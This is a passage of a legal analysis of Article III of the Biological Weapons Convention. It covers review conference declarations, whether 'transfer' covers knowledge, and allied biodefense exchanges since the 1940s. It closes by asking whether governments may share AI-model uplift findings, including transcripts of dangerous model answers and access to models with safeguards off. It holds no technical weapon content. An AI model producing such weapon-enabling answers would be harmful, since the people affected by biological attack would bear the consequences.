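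The Sixth Review Conference repeated all three statements in 2006. The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduces the 2006 wording, which delegates used as their starting point. The 2006 version calls for "effective national export controls" and mentions both direct and indirect transfers. A new paragraph asks states to protect and safeguard dangerous agents and toxins, including by controlling who has access to them, but does not ask them to safeguard information.

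The parties have not always agreed. Delegates discussed common guidelines for transfers in 1996 but adopted none. The Fifth Review Conference failed in 2001 and again when it resumed in 2002. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) reports that the committee reviewing the Convention article by article met 11 times without reaching consensus. The statements on Article III therefore come from earlier years, before governments had any AI uplift findings to share.

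### How far the statements bind

A Review Conference's final declaration does not amend the Convention, so it could not add "information" to the list of items in Article III. Amendments have their own procedure and bind only the states that accept them.

A declaration can, however, affect what the existing words mean. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties on how to read their treaty. An agreed statement that "any recipient whatsoever" includes subnational groups fits that description well. Pearson writes, more loosely, that the declarations have enabled parties to "extend their understandings" of the Convention and so strengthen the ban. The parties also treat the declarations as a lasting record. Before the 2022 conference, they asked the Implementation Support Unit to compile the "additional understandings and agreements"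 that earlier conferences had reached on each article.

The ban on use shows how far such an understanding can go. Article I does not expressly ban the use of biological weapons. The British draft did, but the Soviet bloc left the ban out because it thought the Geneva Protocol had settled the matter. In 1996 the parties restored by declaration what the negotiators had dropped in 1971, stating that any use without a peaceful or protective purpose is "effectively a violation of Article I". For research, however, the declaration only appeals to scientists, through their governments, to support work with a peaceful justification and avoid work that breaches the Convention.

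In a declaration, the parties interpret the treaty when they "affirm" that Article III covers a recipient, but they recommend a way to carry it out when they "call for" export controls or agree that governments "should" check the intended use. A government that ignored a recommendation would face criticism but would not be in breach of the treaty for that reason alone. Pearson describes the annual reports that parties agreed to file as "politically binding", and the calls for export controls seem to have the same force or slightly less.

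The statement on scientific knowledge is partly an interpretation, because it describes how states should not use Article III, but the word "should" also makes it partly a recommendation. It protects only transfers for purposes consistent with the Convention. An institute can cite it when sending an ally test results for defensive use, but a state cannot cite it to justify sending the same results to a weapons program.

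### Can a state "transfer" knowledge?

The assistance clause clearly covers know-how, since advice and training are among the most useful forms of help a weapons program can receive. Whether the transfer clause also covers it is disputed. If it does, the ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" applies to sharing know-how with companies and individuals as well as governments.

The wording of Article III suggests that it does not cover knowledge, because every item it lists is a physical thing. The article on peaceful exchange, now Article X, was in the same text and refers to "scientific and technological information" alongside equipment and materials. Since the negotiators worked on both articles in the same weeks, they probably left information out of Article III deliberately.

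The parties have also read the clause this way, applying the transfer promise to items and the assistance promise to help. In 1996 they welcomed assurances from new members that they had not transferred the listed items to anyone or assisted any state or international organization in making or acquiring them.

The general purpose criterion is also hard to apply to knowledge because it depends partly on quantity. An inspector can ask why a laboratory holds 100 liters of a culture, but the same question makes no sense for a method, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. To apply the transfer clause to knowledge, an interpreter would have to drop the quantity test and judge by type and purpose alone.

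*A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC* (Zanders, 2004) makes the fullest case that Article III covers knowledge, starting from how weapons programs grow. Jean Pascal Zanders, then at the BioWeapons Prevention Project in Geneva, wrote the paper for an international commission on weapons of mass destruction. He argues that technology includes knowledge and skills as well as materials and machines, and that the technologies relevant to biological weapons are often intangible because they include "data, processes and expertise".

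He distinguishes four ways in which a transfer can feed a biological weapons program:

- A supplier hands over finished biological munitions.
- A supplier provides technology with both peaceful and hostile uses, knowing that the recipient wants a weapon.
- A supplier provides the same technology without knowing this.
- The recipient uses the technology peacefully at first and decides much later to build a weapon with the skills and facilities it has gained.

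Zanders notes that there are few, if any, known cases of finished munitions being handed over, so a transfer clause limited to weapons and agents would rarely apply to what governments most worry about. On his account, the Convention prohibits any transfer of technology from a permitted purpose to a prohibited one and does not separate civilian from military technology. A vaccine method, for example, may lawfully pass from a civilian laboratory to an army medical unit. If technology includes expertise, the prohibition can also cover transfers of expertise.

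His proposals follow the same logic. He wanted companies and research institutes to earn accreditation by meeting international transparency standards. This would simplify exchanges between them and make both supplier and recipient accountable for how the technology was used. The scheme covered exchanges of scientists as well as goods, because skilled people carry knowledge with them.

Zanders's argument is good policy analysis but weaker as a reading of Article III. He was designing a monitoring system, and he based it on the Convention's overall distinction between permitted and prohibited purposes. He mentions Article III mainly as the treaty's "non-proliferation provision" and does not explain how expertise fits the list of agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. The Convention can forbid a flow of expertise to another state's weapons program without the transfer clause,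 because the assistance clause covers it. His account shows that the treaty would be ineffective if it ignored knowledge, but not that the word "transfer" must include knowledge.

Some government practice also supports the broader reading. Zanders reports that many advanced countries fear the spread of knowledge and skills as well as materials, and cite Article III to justify their controls on technology. This practice would be strong evidence of what the article means if all the parties accepted it, but developing countries regard access to biotechnology as a right under Article X and see many of the controls as an obstacle to it.

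The best textual argument that Article III's ban on transfers covers knowledge is the parties' statement that states should not use the article to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge. The parties applied the word "transfers" to knowledge, and the warning would have been unnecessary if Article III had no bearing on knowledge. But the warning also makes sense on the narrower reading. A government could refuse to share a method on the ground that sharing it would assist a weapons program, and the parties may have wanted to discourage that excuse. Neither the 1996 nor the 2006 declaration lists knowledge among the things a state may not transfer.

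Modern biology has made the line between an object and its description less clear than it was in 1971. Laboratories can now build some viruses from a genetic sequence, and the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial resembled that process. Someone who sends a complete sequence with reliable instructions has, in effect, sent most of the virus. A lawyer could call this an "indirect" transfer and point out that since 1996 the parties have read Article I to cover artificially created agents and their components. But a component is still a piece of matter. Many such sequences have also been public for years, and a reading that treated every publication as a transfer to "any recipient whatsoever" would prohibit much ordinary science. To avoid that result, an interpreter would have to ask in each case why the sender shared the information.

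The spread of knowledge was already a concern when the treaty was written. In the preface to its study, dated September 1971, SIPRI says its researchers had considered whether publishing so much about these weapons might help the weapons proliferate. They decided that the benefit of informing the public outweighed the risk, and added that "Governments find things out for themselves." They treated publication as a matter of judgment and did not suggest that any treaty might forbid it. The preface shows that people had thought about the problem, even though the list omits knowledge, but an institute's view is not evidence of what the negotiators intended.

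On balance, the narrower reading is better. It fits the list of items, the contrast with Article X and the way the parties restated the article in 1996. It also leaves no gap in the ban between governments, because the assistance clause covers know-how that helps another state make a weapon. The broader reading has a serious argument from purpose, but it needs the word "transfer" to cover things the list leaves out.

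An uplift finding can be shared at five levels of detail, from a one-line judgment to access to the model with its safeguards off. None of these is an agent, a toxin, a weapon or a means of delivery. An AI model without its safeguards is not "equipment" under Article I either, because its makers did not design it to use biological agents for hostile purposes. When one government shares a finding with another, the relevant part of Article III is therefore the assistance clause. A finding sent only to a private developer would come under Article III if "transfer" included knowledge, or if the developer was used to pass the finding to a state.

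## How have allies interpreted Article III in sharing biodefense work?

Allied governments shared biological warfare research before Article III existed and while they were negotiating it. Their conduct shows what they thought its assistance clause allowed, but it is weaker evidence of what the Convention's other parties thought, because much of the exchange was secret. The declassified American papers on the exchange also treat it as a matter of policy and domestic law, with little discussion of treaties.

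### Weapons partners before 1969

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Canada worked on biological weapons together. Britain tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard Island off the Scottish coast, Canada provided a large test range at Suffield in Alberta, and the United States had the factories. In 1944 Britain ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the Americans, but the war ended before the plant meant to fill them had produced any. Article III makes no exception for allies, so today delivering the bombs would break its transfer clause, and helping Britain to obtain them would break its assistance clause.

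The cooperation continued in peacetime. By 1969 the United States had an agreement with Britain, Canada and Australia to exchange information on chemical and biological warfare, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a classified report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group for the National Security Council. The United States still had an offensive program then, with small stocks of lethal and incapacitating germs and eight aircraft spray devices. The report's description of the agreement does not distinguish offensive from defensive information.

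A second report by the same committee, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), describes a wider set of exchanges. In the early 1960s the United States signed separate agreements with France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Norway to exchange research data, almost all of it on defense against chemical weapons. In the year before the review, the United States sent samples of protective clothing to France and Italy and received a sample of a nerve agent antidote from West Germany. The agreement with France also covered the production and testing of chemical agents and munitions.

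Under the German agreement, the United States had also supplied small samples of agents for testing defensive equipment. The samples were probably chemical, since nearly all these agreements concerned chemical agents. But the same question arises in biology, because a government needs agent samples to test its detectors, and an ally with a larger program is the obvious supplier.

### The exchange after the American renunciation

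On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited the American program to defensive research. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom then said that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, according to the US State Department's account of the treaty.

One reason for the decision was the danger of spreading knowledge. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told Congress that the American program was pioneering a technology that others could easily copy, and that it risked inspiring them to try. His testimony appears in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990). Nuclear weapons already gave the United States the power to kill over large areas, so germ weapons added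 little except the chance that more countries and groups would acquire them.

Nixon's policy allowed research into the offensive side of biology where defense required it. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had agreed in 1969 that even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research. It tried to distinguish a defensive program, which would concentrate on basic research, warning devices, vaccines and treatment, from an offensive one, which would concentrate on mass production, turning agents into weapons and standardizing new munitions. The group said one advantage of the defensive option was that nobody could interpret it as preparation for war, but this proved too optimistic.

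In the 1970 review, spending on offensive biological research falls from $3.5 million in fiscal year 1970 to nothing in 1971. The defensive program for 1971 still included $6.0 million, about a third of its $17.5 million total, to study an enemy's potential to produce agents, its methods of spreading them and the threat from particular agents. Officials later called such work threat characterization, meaning biodefense research that studies what an attacker could do, sometimes by reproducing part of it.

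The exchanges with allies also survived. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group expected them to continue unless they were prohibited by current policy or by two recent American laws restricting the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and biological warfare agents. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971), a 4 February memorandum to the president, records that the committee had approved the review. Senior officials had thus accepted that the exchange could continue six months before the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted the text that became Article III.

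The reviewers recorded that the United States had made no "export or other transfers" of biological warfare agents, toxins or delivery systems and planned none. They discussed the exchange of information with Britain, Canada and Australia under a separate heading and did not count it as a transfer. The two clauses of Article III divide in a similar way. This similarity supports the narrower reading of "transfer", though the reviewers were organizing a report, not interpreting a treaty.

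The group wanted the biological program to be as open as security allowed, partly for political advantage, but advised against disclosing the earlier weapons work because anyone who wanted to start an offensive program could use it. In the same review, it stated that important parts of the technology were already widely known from open sources. Both could be true if the secret records contained useful detail beyond what was public. Researchers now measure uplift by making the same comparison with public information. American officials were therefore willing to keep exchanging information with allies while they withheld weapons records from the rest of the world.

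### What Britain told its allies

Britain came closest to explaining how defense would fit within the proposed ban. On 2 July 1969, eight days before presenting its first draft in Geneva, it told its NATO partners in the North Atlantic Council that the draft would leave parties free to produce biological agents for uses such as vaccines. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, the British also thought the treaty would allow protective and warning devices, but the draft did not specify how much production or testing was consistent with defense.

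When Britain proposed to forbid help with research aimed at producing banned agents, it was exchanging information with three allies, including the United States, which still had biological weapons. Help with the American offensive program would have been hard to defend under the draft, but Nixon ended that program four months later. Britain presumably saw no conflict between its proposal and exchanges for defense, since its own defenses relied on the partnership.

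This is an inference from Britain's conduct. The statement to NATO covered what a party could do for itself, and no version of the assistance clause then existed outside the British draft. The statement still shows that NATO governments had discussed the defensive exception before the negotiations began, so none would have been surprised when others continued defensive work under the treaty.

### What the Senate heard

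Nixon sent the Convention to the Senate on 10 August 1972. The Foreign Relations Committee set it aside for two years because senators and the administration disagreed over whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam.

Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified on both treaties on 10 December 1974. The text by Iklé, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, begins with tear gas and herbicides and then turns to the Convention. He told the senators that the United States had already destroyed its stockpile and converted its biological warfare facilities to peaceful uses. He conceded that compliance was difficult to verify in relatively closed societies, especially the ban on development, and gave three reasons to join anyway:

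- Biological weapons had doubtful military value, so the United States gave up no useful option and verification mattered less.
- The weapons were particularly repugnant from a moral point of view.
- Wide membership could discourage a misguided and secretive military competition in biology.

He did not mention Article III, defensive research or the exchange agreements with allies. He did report that every NATO member except France had signed the Convention and that Britain had completed its parliamentary procedures for ratification.

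Iklé's silence could mean that the administration saw no legal difficulty in sharing defensive research, since an official who expected the treaty to disrupt an agreement with Britain, Canada and Australia would have had good reason to warn the Senate. But he may have had other priorities, because the Protocol dispute was still unsettled and the administration wanted a quick vote. His statement contained no legal opinion on such sharing, so the Senate had no interpretation in it to endorse.

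Six days later the Senate approved the Convention 90 to 0 (Voteview, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*). President Ford signed the ratification documents on 22 January 1975.

Officials considered compliance more closely once the treaty was in force. Its parties had until 26 December 1975 to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, Deputy Secretary of State Ingersoll told the White House that the government also had to make sure the agencies' future activities complied. In a memorandum with the same title, National Security Adviser Scowcroft passed on to Ford a proposal that every federal agency certify its compliance. By January 1976 all department and agency heads had done so. Staff director Gathright, writing on Ford's behalf, then asked the agencies to study what else the United States had to do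 to implement the treaty. The study was due in late February.

On 23 December 1975, three days before the deadline, Scowcroft also approved "vulnerability studies" as permissible under the Convention, according to the journal article *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent*. The decision did not expressly authorize creating new pathogens or methods of making weapons in order to assess a threat. American policy therefore allowed research into how an enemy might attack but left unclear how much of the attack an agency could reproduce.

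### The standing channels

Allies now exchange defensive research through several overlapping arrangements:

| Channel | Members and dates | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Cooperation Program | The United States, Britain and Canada from 1957, Australia from 1965 and New Zealand from 1969 | Defense research across many fields, including chemical, biological and radiological defense |
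| Four-nation agreement in the 1969 and 1970 reviews | The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, in force by 1969 | Chemical and biological information |
| Memorandum on chemical, biological and radiological defense | The United States, Britain and Canada from 2000, joined later by Australia | Research, development and purchasing of defensive equipment |
| NATO standardization | NATO members | Common procedures and techniques for their armed forces |

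The Technical Cooperation Program grew out of a 1957 agreement between President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to pool scientific effort. The 1969 and 1970 reviews do not name the four-nation agreement, which may have been part of this program or separate from it. The group described the four-nation agreement in 1969 as an exchange of chemical and biological "warfare" information, and dropped that word in 1970. The change fits the new defensive policy, but it may only be a variation in drafting.

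Three of the four channels began before the Convention, so their founding terms could not have referred to it. The signatories of the fourth, the memorandum of 2000, were already bound by the Convention, and the memorandum's title limits it to defense matériel. That limit is legally useful even without a reference to Article III, because a government that receives research under the memorandum has accepted a defensive purpose. Using the research for weapons would break the agreement as well as the Convention.

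Allies share more than research through NATO. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that members were trying to standardize all nuclear, chemical and biological operating procedures, both to let their forces fight together and to save money on research, testing and production. NATO strategy called for passive defenses such as masks and shelters against biological attack, and relied on conventional and nuclear forces for deterrence. Since 2007 NATO has had an accredited center in the Czech town of Vyškov that works on defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

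France, a NATO ally, did not join the Convention until 1984, nearly a decade after it took effect in 1975. It had abstained in the UN vote on the Convention because it considered the international controls inadequate, although it banned biological weapons in its own law in 1972. Article III's assistance clause covers help to "any State", whether or not that state is a party, so NATO members that had ratified the Convention could share defensive procedures with France only on the understanding that this did not help it acquire weapons. Their continued cooperation suggests that they judged an exchange by its purpose and did not require the recipient to be a party.

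### The projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly reproduced parts of a biological weapons program to study the threat. Brugger points out in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the disclosure came weeks after the United States rejected the protocol meant to strengthen the Convention. The Times of London summarized the three projects and the arguments over them among American officials.

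| Project | What the agency did | Main question under Article I | What sharing with an ally could involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (CIA) | Built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb that officials feared could reach the black market | Does a copy of a weapon still count as a weapon if its purpose is defensive? | Test data, drawings or the model itself |
| Bacchus (Pentagon) | Built a small production plant to learn whether a hostile state or terrorist group could do so undetected | Is the plant "equipment" designed for hostile use? | Signs that would reveal such a plant, or a list of parts and methods |
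| Jefferson (Pentagon) | Planned to engineer a more potent anthrax bacterium to test the vaccine given to American troops | Do the type and quantity have a protective justification? | Vaccine results, the method or the strain |

The CIA's lawyers concluded that the agency's work complied with the treaty, but other officials disagreed. A Clinton aide complained that the agencies had not kept the White House fully informed.

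The critics' strongest argument was that the exception for protective purposes did not cover the bomb. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, argued that this exception applies only to agents and toxins. The second part of Article I bans weapons and delivery systems designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and contains no similar exception. On this view, a government can justify keeping a flask of anthrax for a vaccine trial, but cannot justify a working bomb on protective grounds.

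The answer to this argument depends on the word "designed". The CIA built its model to find out how the Soviet weapon would perform, so a defender could say that the model had no hostile purpose. But the original was designed for a hostile purpose, and a faithful copy would work just as well if somebody filled and dropped it. An incomplete model, without a fuse for example, would be easier to defend. Jefferson was easier to defend than the CIA's model because the general purpose criterion expressly allows agents with a protective justification, provided that the laboratory made only as much as the vaccine tests required.

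The same distinction affects what the United States could have shared. If the model bomb was a banned weapon, the transfer clause would have forbidden sending it to any ally, even one that wanted it only to test its detectors. The test results would have come under the assistance clause, and the question would have been whether they helped the ally make or acquire a weapon. A warning that a certain type of bomblet spreads germs efficiently would be useful for civil defense, while measurements that showed how to improve the bomblet could help a designer. In 2001, officials disagreed about whether the projects themselves were lawful. Resolving that would not have determined whether the agencies could share every result.

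Allied governments said little in public, but according to the Acronym Institute they expressed consternation in private. Brugger described the international reaction as slight, despite concern that the programs might violate the Convention. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States that autumn, which made it a difficult time to criticize American biodefense work as excessive. The allies' public restraint is therefore weak evidence that they thought the projects lawful.

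SIPRI raised the question of their legality, and The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal edited by the Harvard Sussex Program, objected to the secrecy. Its editors argued that other states would generally be reassured if a government routinely declared where it did biodefense work and what kind. If the same facts emerged only through a leak, they could weaken restraints on borderline work and help officials elsewhere who wanted programs of their own. Secret exchanges between allies carry the same risk, since a foreign government that discovers one has to guess its purpose.

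On the day of the disclosure, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke defended the department's record by revealing that it was working with a Russian state laboratory at Obolensk on protection against anthrax, according to the Acronym Institute. In August the laboratory had applied to Russia's export control commission for a license to send an anthrax strain to the US Centers for Disease Control, and the commission had not yet decided. Neither government treated Article III as an absolute bar to sending a dangerous germ to another country for defensive research. This is more telling than an exchange between close allies would be, because the two governments had long distrusted each other's biological programs. The proposed transfer also had a named recipient, a stated purpose and a commission that could refuse it.

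Since then, American agencies have made treaty review a more regular part of threat characterization. A Defense Department directive on arms control compliance requires officials to seek clearance before starting work that could reasonably raise a treaty compliance question. The Department of Homeland Security, which took on much of this research after its creation in 2002, set up its own compliance reviews. An American review can establish that a project has a protective purpose, but compliance with the assistance clause also depends on what the ally will do with the results.

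### How national laws treat the recipient's purpose

British and American statutes are more explicit about recipients than either government's statements on biodefense. The US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which took effect in 1990, makes it a crime to develop, transfer or possess biological agents "for use as a weapon", or to knowingly help a foreign state or any organization do so. The act defines that phrase to exclude protective and other peaceful purposes. Meselson told the House Judiciary Committee that the law would make American citizens or firms less likely to aid any nation, group or individual seeking such weapons.

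Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974, which Parliament amended in 2001 to cover transfers, prohibits transferring an agent or toxin if the sender knows or has reason to know that it is likely to be kept or used for something other than a peaceful or protective purpose. A British laboratory could therefore send a culture to an American vaccine program without committing this offense, but would commit it by sending the same culture to a buyer it had reason to suspect of making weapons.

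Neither the British nor the American law settles what Article III means between governments. Legislators often make crimes narrower than the treaty behind them so that courts don't imprison people for innocent mistakes, and a state may be responsible for help that no individual could be convicted of giving. But the laws show that Britain and the United States implement the article by considering purpose and knowledge rather than banning all dealings with weapons-related material. Both laws cover agents and assistance to weapons programs in general, and neither has a specific rule for sharing defensive findings with an ally.

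### What long practice can prove

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take into account any later practice in applying a treaty "which establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Such practice can carry as much weight as a formal agreement on interpretation. Exchanges among allies are hard to count as such practice because the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and only a handful take part in these exchanges.

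The exchanges before 1972 are part of the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, not later practice, and an interpreter may use them as supplementary evidence. They are quite strong evidence of what Britain, Canada and the United States intended, because the three governments had a working exchange when they negotiated the article and the United States had decided to keep it.

The UN International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on later practice offer some guidance for the period since 1975. They allow for an agreement in which only some parties act and the rest accept what they do. Silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction. The weight of the practice also depends on how clear and specific it is and how often states repeat it.

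Allied exchange meets the repetition criterion, having continued through several arrangements for more than half a century, but it is weaker on the other points. Governments cannot accept by silence what they do not know about, and the 1969 and 1970 American reviews were classified. Other parties could have learned that the Technical Cooperation Program existed, but not necessarily which biological results its members shared. Few states would feel obliged to object to allies working together on masks and vaccines in general.

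States can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to law. The Soviet Union, for instance, violated the Convention with a vast secret weapons program, so its failure to protest against Western biodefense is hardly evidence of a considered legal opinion. Some governments may have wanted to avoid scrutiny of their own laboratories, and others may have lacked proof or not wanted to quarrel with the United States. Not every party has been silent, since Russia has complained about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

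In a case about Japanese whaling that the International Court of Justice decided in 2014, Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to interpret the whaling treaty. The court refused to treat them as establishing an agreement between the parties, because many had passed without the support of all member states, and in particular without Japan's. The few allies that have exchanged biodefense research have a weaker claim than the whaling states did to speak for all parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, since they have done so largely out of public view and without a vote.

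Interpreters may still consider the practice of some parties as a supplementary aid, alongside the drafting history. That practice supports the same reading as the treaty's text and the Review Conferences' statement on scientific knowledge. An ally that cites its own conduct is therefore adding support to a reading that already has a good basis in the treaty. Its position would be much weaker if it relied on that conduct alone.

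That support varies with what the allies exchanged. The documented examples include protective clothing, an antidote, detection research and common military procedures. These make it hard to argue that Article III forbids governments to help one another defend against biological weapons. They give much less support for sharing a transcript in which an AI model explains how to overcome an obstacle to making such a weapon, because the public record contains no comparable exchange of working instructions that other parties could have agreed to.

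## Could passing findings to an allied government breach Article III?

Whether one government may send another a detailed record of an AI model's dangerous answers depends on Article III's assistance clause, because past exchanges among allies do not settle the question. Sharing a finding breaches the clause if the recipient state is making or otherwise acquiring a banned item and the finding helps it do so. The sender probably also has to know what the recipient is doing, although Article III mentions neither knowledge nor intent. On this reading, the exchanges between the UK and US institutes are almost certainly lawful, but a government that knowingly sent the same findings to a weapons program could breach the clause. Whether testers may draw dangerous answers out of a model is a separate question under Article I.

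### Is the recipient making or acquiring a banned item?

The clause forbids help to "any State", and international law treats a government's agencies as parts of one state. When the UK institute sends a finding to its American partner, it therefore helps the United States, whichever agency uses the result. If Britain knew that a weapons laboratory would use the finding, it could not defend itself by saying it had dealt only with a civilian testing body. Sharing a finding does not become unlawful merely because soldiers read it, since Article I allows armed forces to do protective work.

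The United States has renounced biological weapons, but parties to the Convention still accuse one another of breaking it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on treaties to restrain advanced AI, notes that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea, and that Russia has accused the United States, chiefly over laboratories in Ukraine. An allegation does not prove that a program exists. Britain has exchanged defensive research with the United States since before the Convention, so it can judge the Russian claims better than most governments.

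Defensive work that copies a weapon is a harder case. American officials disagreed over whether the CIA's model of a Soviet germ bomb was a banned weapon. If it was, an ally that knowingly supplied data for it would have helped the United States make a banned weapon, even though nobody planned an attack. An AI finding could contribute to a similar project, for instance if a defense laboratory followed an AI model's instructions to test whether they worked.

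A government can breach Article III even if the weapons program it assists never succeeds. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" banned activities. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organization with a formal role in the law of war, interprets those words in its briefing note *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*. It concludes that a state can break this promise even if the banned activity never takes place, because the promise is a separate obligation. Article III has the same form, so a government that trained another country's scientists to make a germ weapon would be in breach even if their program later collapsed.

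The help must still serve a program, or at least a plan for one. In *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the nuclear ban treaty, requires the banned activity to be more than a theoretical possibility. Any country with a pharmaceutical industry could in theory make a biological weapon, so a looser rule would make most biological cooperation suspect.

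The words "encourage" and "induce" apply earlier, since one state can urge another to start a program that does not yet exist. *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Casey-Maslen, 2018) defines encouragement as an effort to persuade, whether or not it works. Casey-Maslen wrote it as a staff member of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which favors a broad ban, but the definition is an ordinary one. The ICRC treats conduct as inducement if it makes the banned activity significantly more attractive. A report that an AI model removes the hardest step in making a weapon might tempt a government that had given up on biological weapons as too difficult. But calling an ordinary test report an inducement would stretch the word's meaning, because the sender is usually giving a warning. The case for inducement would be stronger if the sender knew that the recipient was already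 considering a program.

### Does the finding help?

The assistance clause covers know-how as well as goods, as does its counterpart in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ICRC quotes a leading commentary on that treaty, according to which assistance includes money, specialized personnel and "technological-scientific know-how". Findings at any of the five levels of detail are therefore not exempt merely because they consist of words or numbers.

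In the ICRC's view, help counts as assistance only if it contributes significantly to the banned activity or is likely to do so in the normal course of events. It need not be essential, but remote or minimal contributions don't count. The UN International Law Commission uses nearly the same threshold in its commentary on the 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of when a state is responsible for breaking international law.

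As in measuring uplift, a lawyer applying this test would compare a weapons program that has the finding with the same program without it. A one-line judgment that a model performs worse than experts adds almost nothing to the program, but a transcript that solves a problem its scientists were stuck on could add a great deal.

The comparison favors sharing with the United States, because American companies built most of the models and the US institute can test them itself. A British finding mostly saves the institute time, while a state with no access to those models would gain more from the same document.

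A sender cannot rely entirely on the argument that the recipient would have found the information anyway. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, if the wrongful act would clearly have happened without the help, the helper does not have to compensate for the act itself but can still be responsible for having helped.

Better uplift research will make this element easier to satisfy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study of how much OpenAI's o1 model helped people with a complex laboratory procedure. It recommends that future studies concentrate on the mechanisms of uplift rather than on statistical significance. This is sensible, since small trials rarely produce significant differences and developers need to know what to fix. But an account of the mechanism shows which gap in a person's skills the model fills, and a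 weapons program could also use that information.

Governments have disagreed about how broadly to read "assist" in other treaties. When Australia joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, it declared that the word meant "actual and direct physical participation" in a banned activity. Britain told the other parties in 2003 that it interpreted the word broadly, to include acts such as training others to use mines and planning their use. Under the Australian definition, no written finding would count as assistance. That definition fits poorly with the words "in any way" in Article III, and Britain would struggle to adopt it for biological weapons after taking the opposite view on mines.

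### What must the sender know or intend?

Article III contains no word such as "knowingly" or "intentionally" to specify what lawyers call the mental element. Most of the difficult cases depend on this element, because a sender acting in good faith may not know what an ally will do with a finding.

The International Law Commission's Article 16 is the general rule on helping another state break the law. A state is responsible if it gives the help "with knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act, and if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. The commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and that the act must take place. It explains that a state giving material or financial aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

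The text of Article 16 requires knowledge, but the commentary requires intent. The difference would matter if a government sold equipment to a weapons program purely for money, because it would know what the equipment was for but could claim not to care whether the weapon was ever built. Moynihan (2016), in a Chatham House paper on aiding and assisting, treats the required degree of knowledge or intent as a difficult issue. Nolte and Aust conclude that the rules on complicity are too undeveloped to give clear answers in several modern disputes, including the American practice of secretly moving terrorism suspects between countries. Such disputes have put close US allies in an awkward position.

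The commentary's examples involve much more tangible help than a test report. In 1984 Iran accused Britain of supplying Iraq with military aid that included chemical weapons, and Britain denied it. In 1998 Sudan was accused of letting Iraqi technicians use its installations to make nerve gas, and Iraq's UN representative denied it.

In 2007, the International Court of Justice considered what a helper must know or intend, after Bosnia argued that Serbia had been complicit in the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. The court described Article 16 as customary law, which binds states through their general practice, and saw no difference of substance between complicity and the "aid or assistance" in that article. It held that a helper must at least know that the perpetrators intend to destroy the group, and left open whether the helper must share that intent. It did not find Serbia complicit, because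 the evidence did not show that the authorities in Belgrade knew of this intent when they supplied the help.

The court applied a lower standard to the separate duty to prevent genocide. A state breaks that duty if it fails to act when it knows, or should normally know, of a serious danger, and the court found that Serbia had broken it. Article III bans helping rather than imposing a duty to prevent, so if the court's approach carries over, a mere risk that an ally might misuse a finding would not be enough for a breach. But genocide is defined by a special intent, so a court might require less knowledge when a state has helped with a weapon.

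The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the likely model for Article III, is a limited guide to it because the treaty's ban on assistance is narrower. That ban binds only the five recognized nuclear powers, and only when they help a "non-nuclear-weapon State", so it doesn't stop the United States from helping Britain with its nuclear weapons. Article III exempts no group of states, so an American government that helped Britain make a biological weapon would be in breach.

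Lawyers still disagree about what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows among allies. The United States reportedly keeps nuclear bombs in the Netherlands, and Russia has announced that it is stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, argues that certain arrangements of this kind are lawful. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds the treaty's first two articles deeply ambiguous, even after examining the drafting history and later practice. The dispute is mostly about bombs and who controls them, so it offers little guidance on the mental element, but it shows that close allies can act on a convenient reading for decades without settling the law.

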